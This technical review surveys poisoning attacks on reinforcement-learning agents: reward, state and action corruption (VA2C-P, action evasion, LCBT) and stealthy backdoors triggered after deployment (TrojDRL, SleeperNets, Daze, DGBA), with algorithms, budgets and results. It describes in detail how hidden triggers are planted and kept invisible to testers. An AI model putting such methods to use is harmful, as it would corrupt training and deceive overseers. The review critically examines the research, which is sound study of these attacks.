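The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weight is the product of the probability ratios of all the episode's actions, so it can become very large or very small in long episodes. In a 100-step episode, the weight is about 13,800 if every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9. With few episodes, one or two of them determine the whole estimate.

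VA2C-P weights single actions instead of whole episodes, and subtracts a baseline:

$$\hat L(\check\pi) = \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\check\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t|s_t)}\Big(G_t - \tilde V(s_t)\Big).$$

Here $G_t$ is the true discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\tilde V$ is a value network that the attacker trains on the true rewards before altering them. Sun and colleagues call this network the adversarial critic. It is more accurate than the learner's own value network, which has to fit the altered data. The formula is essentially TRPO's objective with true advantages in place of corrupted ones, and the attacker minimises it where the learner would maximise it. Like TRPO's objective, it doesn't account for the new policy visiting different states.

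Suppose a corrupted update would lower the mouse's probability of going left from 50% to 43%. The weights are then 0.86 for left-going episodes and 1.14 for right-going ones, and the true advantages are +3.5 and −3.5. The weighted average is −0.49 per episode, which exactly equals the change in the true return, from 5.5 to 5.01, because the mouse makes only one choice.

To find the false rewards, the attacker uses projected gradient descent, a method that takes small downhill steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. For each batch, the attacker does the following:

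1. Simulate the learner's update on the clean batch, to know what policy it would produce.
2. Add a small amount to one reward, simulate the update again, and note how much $\hat L$ changes. Do this for every reward in the batch.
3. Shift all the rewards a little in the directions that lower $\hat L$. If the total change now exceeds $p$, scale it back.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until $\hat L$ stops falling or a set number of rounds is over.
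5. Compare the corrupted and clean policies, apply the quantile rule, and pass on one batch or the other.

For a plain policy-gradient learner, the attacker can use calculus to find the result of the second step without any trial updates. PPO has no such formula, so the attacker has to simulate the updates. A HalfCheetah episode contains 1,000 rewards, so one round takes 1,000 simulated updates. If ten rounds are enough, the attacker has to run 10,000 simulated updates for every real one, and finish them between the end of the episode and the learner's next update. It has to do this even for updates it then decides not to attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the high computational burden, and Xu and Singh later reported that their own attack ran about 50 times faster in the same code.

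The attack depends on how $U$ measures power. In the maze under NPG, the lowest-power way to make both directions look equally good is to change three rewards in every episode, lowering the first step left by 2.5 and the cheese by 2.2, and raising the crumb by 2.5. This takes a power of 2.4. An attacker who changes the reward for only one piece of cheese has to lower it by 78 to get the same result, which takes a power of 14. A root mean square gives large changes more weight, so VA2C-P will tend to spread small changes over the whole batch, whereas the reward-flip attack concentrates large changes on a few rewards.

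The same method covers attacks on observed states and on actions, with a separate measure of the attacker's power for each. An attacker who can corrupt all three kinds of data can calculate the best corruption of each kind at every update and use whichever changes the policy most. The choice depends partly on how much power the attacker has for each kind.

### Attacking without the learner's parameters

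Every part of VA2C-P requires the attacker to simulate the learner's next update. A white-box attacker can start from a copy of the current policy, but a black-box attacker has to train an imitation of it. The attacker trains the imitation with the learner's algorithm on the same batches the learner receives, whether corrupted or clean. The attacker then plans each attack against the imitation and relies on the attack also working against the real learner.

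Attacks on neural networks often transfer in this way, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on deep Q-learning as support. But the imitation starts from its own initial parameters, and the algorithm never corrects it to match the learner. The attacker could fit the imitation to the learner's recorded actions, which contain information about its policy, but the algorithm uses them only as training data. An error in the imitation also affects the importance weights, because the attacker has to use the imitation's action probabilities as the denominator.

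The attacker can't imitate the learner without knowing its update algorithm, although an appendix to the paper defines the black-box attacker as one who knows only the observations. Knowing that the learner uses PPO isn't quite enough, because the result of an update also depends on the step size, the number of passes over the batch and the shape of the network. A wrong guess at any of these would make the imitation drift further from the learner.

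### Experiments on lowering the return

The 2020 experiments tested PPO, A2C and two other policy-gradient learners, VPG and ACKTR. VPG is the plain policy gradient, and ACKTR is a trust-region method that uses a low-compute approximation to the Fisher matrix. The five environments were CartPole, LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft), Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. All policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, and every result is an average over 10 random seeds.

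Sun and colleagues compared VA2C-P with clean training and with two weaker attackers. One picked $C$ updates at random and changed the rewards in a random direction with the same power. The other, AC-P, also picked its updates at random but used the adversarial critic to decide how to attack. These comparisons separate the effect of aiming the corruption (AC-P against the random attacker) from the effect of choosing when to attack (VA2C-P against AC-P).

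Both attacks that use a critic lowered the learners' rewards more than random corruption did, and VA2C-P was more effective than AC-P in almost all cases. In a demonstration with A2C on Hopper, random corruption barely changed how the body moved, while VA2C-P with the same budget kept it from hopping forward.

Random corruption sometimes raised the learner's reward, partly because of the delayed effects of actions and partly because of geometry. A random change to the rewards is as likely to push the policy the right way as the wrong way. In a batch with $N$ rewards, it also typically has only about $1/\sqrt N$ of the effect of a perfectly aimed change with the same power, or about 3% for an episode of 1,000 steps.

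A random attacker is therefore easy to beat. Comparing VA2C-P with AC-P is more informative because it isolates the effect of the quantile rule, and VA2C-P did better fairly consistently. The experiments don't include a simple systematic attack, such as reversing the sign of every reward and scaling it to the same power. Comparing against one would show whether the thousands of simulated updates are worth the computation.

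The length of training also matters. VPG and PPO trained for 1,000 episodes, but A2C and ACKTR trained for only 80,000 steps in total. That is 80 full-length HalfCheetah episodes, or just over three of the 25,000-step batches that Zhang and colleagues used for TRPO. An untrained policy does badly on these tasks, so an attacker can succeed in a short run just by slowing the learner down. The learner might have recovered with more training, particularly after the attacker had used all $C$ attacks.

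The black-box version was less effective than the white-box one but still lowered the reward. Switching between corrupting states, actions and rewards did significantly more damage than corrupting any one of them alone. Sun and colleagues also tried the attack on soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. They corrupted the rewards at every update with a power of 0.6, and the learner earned significantly less reward. This attacker has to alter each small batch as the learner draws it from its store of old data. An attacker who could only add or change records in the store wouldn't know which ones the learner would use next.

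### Experiments on forcing a chosen action

The main targeted tests used CartPole and LunarLander, with a target policy of always going right. Sun and colleagues measured success as the share of the learner's actions that matched the target policy. VA2C-P led the learner to that policy with fairly little attack power, whether it corrupted states, actions or rewards.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues adapted an older attack on deep Q-learning that uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Before the learner sees each new state, this attack shifts every number in the state by a fixed amount, up or down, whichever makes the target action more likely. It failed in most cases, even with access to the learner's parameters, which the original version didn't need, and much more power. They explain that a Q-learner takes whichever action has the highest value, so a small change to the state is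 enough if it gives the target action the highest value. A policy-gradient learner instead draws its actions at random, so if the shifted state raises the probability of going right to 51%, the learner still goes left 49% of the time.

FGSM also does not account for how the learner will update. It is designed to make the learner choose the target action now, but if that action then earns a low reward, the next update makes it less likely. VA2C-P targets the update itself, so the comparison suggests that simulating the learner helps a targeted attack considerably.

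The target in these tests, always going right, is about as simple as a target can be. It defeats a learner that is trying to balance a pole, but a network can produce it by raising a single output and ignoring its inputs. A particular gait in Walker requires continuous torques that change from moment to moment with the position and speed of each joint. To teach it, the attacker would have to steer the network towards a whole function of the state, through batches that contain only the states the current policy reaches. In the main experiments on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, the attacker only had to stop the learner from moving well.

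## Can an attack work without knowing the learning algorithm?

VA2C-P has to simulate the learner's next update, so the attacker must know which algorithm the learner runs. Other attacks avoid this requirement by exploiting the tendency of nearly all reinforcement learners to prefer the actions that have earned the most reward. If the attacker makes different actions earn the most, a competent learner should find them, whether it uses PPO or Q-learning. In 2021, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* described a black-box attack on a sequence of unknown learners in an unknown environment. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) developed untargeted attacks on neural-network learners, and Xu and Singh added a targeted attack in 2023. These attacks often work, but most of the experiments use off-policy learners, and there is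 little evidence for PPO.

### What the attacker assumes about the learner

Let $d(a,a')$ be the distance between two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. With discrete actions, it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With continuous actions, it is the Euclidean distance divided by the largest distance possible. Xu and colleagues assume that, in any environment that stays the same during training, an efficient learner finds a nearly optimal policy within $T$ steps and mostly takes nearly optimal actions along the way:

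$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t,\pi^*(s_t)\big)\;\le\;\bar d .$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\zeta$, and both $\bar d$ and $\zeta$ are much smaller than 1.

If the false reward function never changes, the learner still faces a fixed environment, so the attacker can predict roughly what policy the learner will settle on without modelling its updates. To keep the total corruption small, the attacker leaves the rewards for the intended actions unchanged and penalises the others, which the learner should soon stop choosing.

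The attacker needs only the current state, action and reward, and alters each reward as it arrives. VA2C-P waits for a complete batch, so it can't attack a learner that updates after every step.

### Lowering the return

A simple black-box attack adds a fixed amount to the reward at random times. In theory, this should have no effect in HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, because it changes every policy's expected return equally. But when Xu and colleagues tried it there, the best return fell from 9,341 to 6,622 for DDPG and from 9,610 to 7,694 for TD3, both of which are off-policy learners. The random changes make the rewards noisier, which may explain the drop.

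Xu and colleagues' action evasion attack makes certain actions look bad. The attacker picks an arbitrary policy and subtracts Δ from the reward whenever the learner's action comes within a radius $r$ of that policy's choice. Even without knowing which actions are good, the attacker will probably penalise some of them. Suppose a maze has ten crossroads, each with four directions, only one of which leads to the exit. An attacker who penalises one random direction at each crossroads has a 94% chance of penalising the correct direction at least once.

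In a space without walls, the learner could take a detour that avoids the forbidden directions. For such cases, Xu and colleagues propose the action inducing attack, which fixes a random policy and penalises every action further than $r$ from the one that policy would choose. The learner then does best by following that policy closely.

If Δ is large enough, the learner should end up with the best policy that avoids the penalty. With discrete actions, the expected number of poisoned steps is at most $(1-\zeta)\,\bar d\,T+\zeta T$. With continuous actions, the bound divides $\bar d$ by the smallest distance, in any state, between the best unpenalised action and the edge of the penalised region. That distance can easily be zero, in which case the bound gives no limit. For example, if the best torque is penalised, the best unpenalised torque is often right at the edge.

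The MuJoCo experiments ran for 600,000 steps. Xu and colleagues capped the penalty per step, the total per episode and the share of steps the attacker could corrupt.

| Task | Per-step bound Δ | Best average true reward per step | Full penalties allowed per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42 | 12 | 150 |
| Hopper | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| Swimmer | 0.8 | 0.12 | 100 |

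These attacks touch few steps, but each penalty is about 3.5 to 7 times the best average reward. Xu and colleagues measured success by the best policy that the learner produced at any point in training, averaged over 10 runs. This is a demanding test, since one good policy along the way counts against the attacker. On Hopper, without an attack, the off-policy learners SAC and TD3 reached about 3,500. Under attack, they reached:

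| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

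Action evasion did almost nothing at 0.1% and ruined both learners at 2%. Action inducing did less damage at 2% than at 1%, but results varied a lot between runs, so this may be noise. Which attack works better also depends on the task and learner. Action evasion did much more harm to DDPG on HalfCheetah, while action inducing did more harm to a Q-learner on MountainCar. Both attacks failed in some cases, such as against a Q-learner on LunarLander.

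The Hopper results may have more to do with falling than with forbidden actions. The evasion radius was 2, apparently in units of torque, and each of the three torques runs from −1 to 1. A ball of that radius covers at least 52% of the possible actions, and all of them if its centre is near zero torque. If most actions are penalized by 25 and staying upright earns about 1 per step, the easiest way for the agent to limit its losses is to fall over quickly, which ends the episode. A return of 23 fits this explanation well. But falling can't be the whole explanation, because action evasion also worked on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

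Xu and colleagues also argue that the reward flip, which Zhang and colleagues used to test their FPG defence, is too weak and can give a false sense of security. When Xu and colleagues flipped rewards at 1% of steps, TD3 still reached 3,157 on Hopper. But they only reversed the sign ($m = 1$), which hardly changes the average reward at that budget. Their result shows only that a small flip is weak. In the experiments with FPG, TRPO failed at $m = 64$.

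### Steering the learner to a target policy

For a targeted attack, Xu and Singh make the penalty grow with the distance from the target action:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \Delta\, d\big(a_t,\pi^\dagger(s_t)\big).$$

This is called the adaptive target attack, though its rule stays fixed throughout training. If the attack makes the target policy the best one and the learner satisfies the efficiency assumption, the learner's expected average distance from the target actions is at most $\bar d+\zeta$, because the average is at most $\bar d$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and can never exceed 1. Each reward changes by Δ times the distance, so the expected total corruption is at most $(\bar d+\zeta)\,\Delta\, T$. For a fixed $\bar d$, this limit grows in proportion to training time.

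Xu and Singh also prove that their attack gives the target policy at least as large a margin over its rivals as any other attack that changes a reward by at most $\Delta d$ at distance $d$ from the target. The proof does not cover attacks that also reward target actions, which must change the reward at every step. When Xu and Singh tried such an attack on MountainCar with a cap on total corruption, the attacker reached the cap early, and the learner then received true rewards that conflicted with what it had learned.

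They tested a random policy, a half-trained policy and an expert policy as targets. An attacker might choose an expert target to get a particular behaviour without an obvious drop in performance. The table gives the average distance between the learner's actions and the target actions during training.

| Task, learner and bound | Target | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Corruption per step |
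|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, DDPG, Δ = 20 | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| | Half-trained | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC, Δ = 30 | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| | Half-trained | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |
| | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

Two actions drawn uniformly at random are about 0.4 apart on this scale, so the distances of 0.30 and 0.33 on Walker2d are a fairly loose match. The corruption exceeds 9 per step, nearly twice the best average true reward. The random targets were easier to teach than the expert, even though the true rewards favour the expert. This may be because a random network outputs similar torques in most states and soon makes the robot fall, so the learner has little to copy.

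On HalfCheetah, Xu and Singh attacked TD3 with Δ = 50. They limited total corruption to an average of at most 7.5 per step, enough to apply the full penalty at 15% of steps. The learner moved quickly towards the target and, late in training, drifted away from it only slowly, so the effect could continue after the budget ran out.

The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), describes the attack as universally efficient against any efficient learner. An efficient learner here is one that satisfies the assumption, so the claim is limited to those learners. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same aim for learners that train on a fixed dataset.

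### PPO and the comparison with VA2C-P

The results for DDPG, TD3 and SAC may not apply to PPO. These off-policy learners store experience and reuse it, so one false reward can influence many updates. PPO makes several passes over each batch and then discards it.

Xu and colleagues included PPO among their continuous-control learners and compared action evasion with VA2C-P on Swimmer. The PPO learner trained for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the measure was its average return over the whole of training:

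| Attack on PPO in Swimmer | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P, black-box version | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, half-trained policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

The attacks in the last two rows need a good policy in advance, which a black-box attacker wouldn't have. Even with a random policy, action evasion did over three times as much damage as VA2C-P. It also took 136 seconds to compute, compared with 7,050 seconds for VA2C-P.

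Both attacks had the same budget, and Xu and colleagues ran them in the original VA2C-P code without changing its training or attack procedures. But the test conditions favored a simple attack. The attacker could corrupt every update, so VA2C-P gained nothing from its rule for choosing when to attack. The attack power of 1 was enough to change every reward by 1, about eight times the best average reward in Swimmer, and careful planning matters less with that much power. A comparison at lower power, where the attacker could corrupt only some of the updates, would be more informative.

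Xu and Singh ran a targeted comparison, also with PPO on Swimmer, at half that power. The target was the same action in every state, and the two attacks did about equally well. Xu and Singh say the comparison wasn't fair to their attack because VA2C-P had white-box access this time. The comparison also used VA2C-P's measure of power, which their attack was not designed for. Neither comparison shows that a black-box attacker can teach PPO a complicated gait.

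### Replacing the learner's actions

An attacker who can't change the rewards may still be able to intercept the learner's actions. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) calls this action poisoning. As with the shove in the maze, the learner credits the outcome to the action it chose.

The mouse's maze now has a third passage, which leads straight ahead to a dead end worth nothing. The attacker wants the mouse to go right, to the crumb worth 2. Whenever the mouse chooses left, the attacker sends it to the dead end, so the mouse learns that left is worth nothing. The attacker does not interfere when the mouse chooses right.

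In general, the attacker replaces non-target actions with the worst available action, assuming that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Let $V^\dagger$ and $Q^\dagger$ be the values under the target policy, and let the gap be the smallest difference $V^\dagger(s)-\min_a Q^\dagger(s,a)$ in any state and at any step. If the attacker uses the worst action with probability $\alpha$ and the target action otherwise, each non-target choice adds at least $\alpha$ times the gap to the learner's apparent regret. The expected number of such choices is therefore at most

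$$\frac{\text{regret}}{\alpha\times\text{gap}} .$$

An attacker who knows the environment would set $\alpha = 1$. A black-box attacker has to find the worst action by experiment. LCB-H does this by estimating $Q^\dagger$ from past episodes and picking the action with the lowest plausible value, so it also tries actions it knows little about. In episodes of $H$ steps, it sets $\alpha = 1/H$ and substitutes the target action the rest of the time. This gives the attacker many records of the target policy and keeps the importance weights below about 2.7, so that a few episodes can't dominate the estimates.

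With probability at least $1-4\zeta$, the number of replaced actions is at most

$$\frac{H\left(G+2H^2\sqrt{G\log(1/\zeta)}\right)}{\text{gap}}+\frac{307\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,H^4\log(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T/\zeta)}{\text{gap}^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $G$ bounds the learner's dynamic regret, which compares each episode with the best policy for that episode. Ordinary regret wouldn't be enough, because the attacker's replacements change as its estimates improve.

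Liu and Lai attacked three table-based learners in a world with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. Over a billion episodes, the number of corrupted steps grew only logarithmically with time, nearly matching an attack that knew the environment. The bound is far too loose to explain this. The gap in that world can't exceed 0.6, the largest difference between rewards at the last step, so the bound's second term alone is above 12 billion, more than the 10 billion steps in the whole experiment.

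### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, Luo and colleagues use the matching radius $r_a$ to define a target set,

$$\mathcal A^\dagger(s)=\{a:\ \|a-\pi^\dagger(s)\|\le r_a\},$$

and intervene only when the learner's action falls outside it. Their 2024 attack, LCBT, searches for bad replacements with a tree. Each node covers a region of the action space, and the attacker splits a region in two once it has sampled it often enough. The search then follows the branch with the lowest estimated value, so it divides bad regions most finely.

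The attack requires that the best policy within the target sets is never the worst choice in any state. For LCBT's tree with $n$ action dimensions, the corruption needed for the search grows roughly as the number of episodes to the power $n/(n+2)$, which is 1/3 for one dimension and 3/4 for HalfCheetah's six torques. It also grows with the number of cells into which the attacker divides the state space. Luo and colleagues used 16 cells for a one-dimensional task and 59,049 for a five-dimensional one, or nine intervals per dimension. Nine intervals per dimension would produce about 31 billion cells for the standard Hopper task, which has 11 observed numbers.

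PPO is used only in the one-dimensional task, where a slider moves along a rail for up to ten steps. Longer moves give a higher reward, while falling off gives −1 and ends the episode. The target policy keeps the slider within the middle 70% of the rail. Under LCBT, PPO's actions matched the target 98.6% of the time after 300,000 training steps and 99.5% after 400,000.

This is a strong result, but the task suits the attacker. Replacing one action can throw the slider off the rail from almost any position, so a severe punishment is almost always available. The target policy is also a good one, earning up to 0.7 per step, while the best policy earns up to 1.

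Under LCBT, the attacker didn't need to know which algorithm the learner used, but the outcome still depended on it. In two tasks where a vehicle or other object moves towards a central point, TD3 matched the target 97% to 99% of the time, while DDPG matched it 71% to 73% of the time in two dimensions and 53% to 65% in five. Luo and colleagues didn't test LCBT on MuJoCo tasks.

### Learners that explore poorly

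The PPO learner on Swimmer probably wasn't efficient in the required sense. Without an attack, its return averaged 30 over training, while the best policies on that task reach about 120. Xu and colleagues note that PPO learned less well in the VA2C-P code than in their own. Action evasion still halved the learner's return. An untargeted attack can succeed against a weak learner because the attacker only has to make the learner's policy worse.

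A targeted attack depends more on exploration, because the learner has to find the target policy. Xu and colleagues argue that common methods such as occasional random actions or added noise explore well enough to satisfy their assumption, but that isn't true in every environment. The adaptive target attack uses a fixed false reward function, so it can be as slow as the fixed attacks of Zhang and colleagues when the target behaviour involves states the learner seldom reaches.

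Poor exploration can also preserve damage. If a Hopper learner tried all torques equally often, the evasion attacker would use up a budget of 2% within about 23,000 of the 600,000 steps, and the learner would receive true rewards for the rest of training. Since SAC and TD3 never recovered, either they soon learned to avoid penalised actions, so that the budget lasted, or they did not learn that the penalties had stopped. Recording when the attacker made its last change would show which happened on Hopper. On MountainCar, learners rarely chose penalised actions after the first few rounds of training, as the premise predicts.

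### Targets that perform badly

With false rewards, a worse target needs a larger penalty. For the target to come out best, every other policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\Delta > \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi^\dagger)}{D(\pi)},$$

where $J$ is the true return and $D(\pi)$ the expected total distance from the target actions over an episode. In HalfCheetah, the best policy earns about 12,000 in 1,000 steps. If its actions are on average 0.5 away from a target that earns nothing, Δ must exceed 24. The value of 50 that Xu and Singh used leaves plenty of room. An attacker with a large enough Δ can thus teach even a terrible policy, provided the learner can find it.

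Action poisoning has a stricter limit because the attacker can only punish the learner with outcomes that the environment already offers. If the mouse's maze had no dead end, the attacker could respond to a left turn only by letting the mouse have the cheese or sending it to the crumb. Going left would never look worse than going right, so the mouse would have no reason to prefer the target.

The attacker could instead swap the two directions every time. The mouse would then learn to go right, because going right leads to the cheese during training. Once the attacker left, going right would lead to the crumb. Liu and Lai consider this kind of swap and reject it because the attacker would have to keep replacing the target action for as long as training lasts.

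When each state has only two actions, the condition in Liu and Lai's theorem requires the target action to be better than the other one in every state. The theorem then covers only target policies that are already optimal. CartPole is such a task, since its only actions are left and right. Sun and colleagues did make CartPole learners always go right by changing their actions, but their method, VA2C-P, may also alter steps at which the learner has already chosen the target action.

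## Can the altered behaviour stay hidden until a trigger appears?

A learner that adopts a bad target policy earns low returns, so its designer will probably notice. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, which lets the policy behave normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its observations. The policy then takes an action that the attacker has picked. The attacker has to act during training to plant the backdoor and again after deployment to show the trigger.

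### Why normal returns reveal so little

Suppose the mouse has learned to go right at the junction when a red light is on and left otherwise. When the light is off, it earns 9 every time, just like the best clean policy, so no number of tests without the light will tell the two apart. Even if the light comes on in 0.5% of episodes, the average return falls only from 9 to 8.965. A tester who doesn't know about the light would have to think of trying it, and camera images allow far too many possible triggers to try them all.

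The attacker therefore has two aims, which *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calls attack success and attack stealth. Success is the probability that the policy takes the target action when it sees the trigger. Stealth means that the policy performs about as well as a clean one on the original task. Because the attacker also wants high returns, they are poor evidence that a policy is clean.

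### Why a fixed reward change can fail

TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack on reinforcement learning, adds the trigger to a few observations during training and replaces the rewards at those steps with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other.

Suppose the target action in the maze is going right and $c = 1$. Under the light, going right earns 1. Going left earns −1 at first but still leads to the cheese, for a total of 8, so the mouse ignores the light. The attack needs a $c$ above 4.5 here, and more if the cheese is bigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any fixed $c$ there is some task in which the attack fails.

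Raising $c$ can spoil the normal behaviour instead. Once the learner has picked up the target action, it earns a bonus at every trigger, so it can gain reward by prolonging the episode to meet more triggers. In a second example from the paper, a slow path takes one step longer than a fast one, and the reward for finishing equals one bonus. The slow path becomes the better choice when γ exceeds 1 minus the share of triggered steps. With triggers on 0.5% of steps, γ must exceed 0.995, so the example alone wouldn't affect many practical learners. A bonus larger than the task's own rewards would cause the problem at a lower γ.

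The dilemma shows up in practice. On Car Racing, a driving game, TrojDRL with $c = 5$ left the learner with 96% of its clean return, but the trigger worked only 18% of the time. Raising $c$ to 10 made the trigger work 73% of the time but cut the return to 27%.

### Rewards that depend on the finished episode

SleeperNets avoids the dilemma by cancelling the trigger's side effects. At a triggered step, the attacker subtracts the discounted future value from the reward, so actions differ only in the bonus for the target action. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier so that the trigger doesn't change the return from normal states.

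Under the light, going left then records −9, and the later cheese brings the total back to 0. Going right records 1, so it stays ahead by 1 however big the cheese is.

The attacker doesn't know these future values, so SleeperNets waits until the episode is over and estimates them from the rewards that followed. It then alters the record before the learner updates its policy. The learner chose its actions without seeing any trigger, so the episode was normal, and the altered steps aren't strictly on-policy data. An independent log of the observations would expose the change.

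Two theorems support the design of SleeperNets. In the altered task, a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggers never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the exact value of the current policy in every state. They cover only optimal policies, so they don't show that PPO will find such a policy or how much poisoning that would take. They also don't limit how large the reward changes can be. Rathbun and colleagues consider this the attack's main weakness, because a learner that scans its rewards for outliers might detect it.

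All the victims in the experiments used PPO with discrete actions. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three training runs. BadRL is an attack that places triggers only where the target action would do the most harm.

| Task | Share of steps poisoned | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
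| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

Agents poisoned by SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the clean return on every task. The paper's introduction gives poisoning rates below 0.05%, which is true of three of the six budgets. The attacker could also stop poisoning whenever the attack's success rate was 100%, which cut the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading. These poisoning rates are shares of time steps, so the contaminated fraction ε can be much higher.

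The attack seems to need a minimum amount of poisoning to work. On Highway Merge, poisoning 0.1% of steps gave an attack success rate of 1.1%, while poisoning 0.25% gave 95.1%. At 5%, the learner's return fell to 77% of the clean level, so too much poisoning reveals the attack.

It is less clear how much the subtraction of future value contributes. On Car Racing, it raised success from 22% to 23% to at least 97%. On Highway Merge, though, SleeperNets reached 100% without the subtraction, using a $c$ of 40, compared with 57% for TrojDRL. Its advantage there must have come from correcting the preceding reward or from altering the episode after it had finished.

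### A backdoor without false rewards

A SleeperNets attacker has to break into the machine that runs the training. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) presents Daze, an attack that assumes the attacker wrote the simulator. Simulators such as MuJoCo take in actions and return states, and users often compute the rewards in their own code, so this attacker can neither see nor change the rewards.

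Daze relies on random actions performing poorly in almost every task. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the learner responds with the target action, it goes on choosing its actions as normal. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while.

Suppose the mouse goes right when the light is on. The simulator then shows it the same junction without the light, and it goes left to the cheese, for a return of 8.1 after one extra step of discounting. If it goes left when the light is on, the simulator picks a direction at random, which is worth 5.5 on average. The mouse therefore learns to go right when the light is on, and after deployment it ends up at the crumb. Every reward in the log is true, so a filter that looks for false rewards would not detect the attack.

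As with SleeperNets, the guarantee covers only optimal policies. Any policy optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action at every trigger and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. Rathbun and colleagues argue that it is enough if the learner sometimes reaches states where random actions hurt, as they do at the junction in the mouse example but not in the corridor.

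Daze was tested on PPO in MuJoCo, with the trigger added to 1% of steps. The target action was −1 for every joint, and an action counted as a match if every component was within 0.2 of −1.

| Task | Attack success | Return with Daze | Clean return | Steps with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |

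These figures are averages over five training runs, and the differences in return are within or close to the normal spread. On Hopper, for instance, the clean return had a standard deviation of 287. The steps with random actions are in addition to the 1% of steps with triggers, so on HalfCheetah the simulator interfered with about 3% of training steps.

Daze worked even better on TD3, an off-policy learner, than on PPO. On HalfCheetah, its success rate against TD3 was 99.5%, with no loss of return. TD3 reached a return of over 14,000 on that task, compared with a modest clean return of 1,736 for PPO, so the backdoor does not seem to need a mediocre policy to stay hidden. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that PPO gets a noisier signal about the consequences of each action, which would make the backdoor harder to learn.

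They also adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions. On the three MuJoCo tasks, TrojDRL succeeded 20% to 66% of the time and SleeperNets at most 7.5%. Both adaptations are simple extensions of attacks designed for discrete actions, so better ones might succeed more often. On a simulated intersection with camera images, the adapted SleeperNets succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Daze, although the learner's return fell by a third under SleeperNets.

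In the MuJoCo experiments, the trigger was an extra number in the state, which made it as easy as possible to recognise. The target, a constant action, was also easy. Rathbun and colleagues then used depth-camera images to train policies for two real robots, one crossing an intersection and one carrying a ball on a plate. When they showed the trigger, the first robot drove into another robot, and the second spun round and dropped the ball. For these robots, they give recordings of individual runs rather than success rates.

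### Did TRPO resist better than PPO?

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, from January 2026, reports success rates on a physical robot. The robot steers by camera and by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The attacker can put a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings. The researchers compared three earlier attacks with their own, DGBA, which trains the policy on a family of similar patches instead of one fixed pattern. All four attacks poisoned 5% of the steps.

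| Attack | Success on PPO | Success on TRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% | +9.4 |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% | −10.5 |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% | −9.4 |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 76.3% | −7.2 |

The researchers attribute the lower rates to TRPO's robustness to perturbations, but the figures only weakly support this. Three attacks did worse on TRPO, TrojDRL did better by about as much, and the average difference is only 4.4 points. The paper reports no trial counts, repeated training runs or error bars. If each rate came from 100 trials, all these differences would be less than two standard errors, even before counting the variation between training runs.

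There is also a problem with the mechanism. DGBA doesn't teach the trigger through false rewards. After each normal PPO update on clean data, it makes a separate update that pushes the policy directly towards the target action on triggered images. PPO's clipping doesn't apply to that second update. If the TRPO version worked the same way, its trust region didn't apply either, and can't have limited the corrupted step. (An attacker who can add updates also controls much more than the training data, which is all that the paper's threat model allows.)

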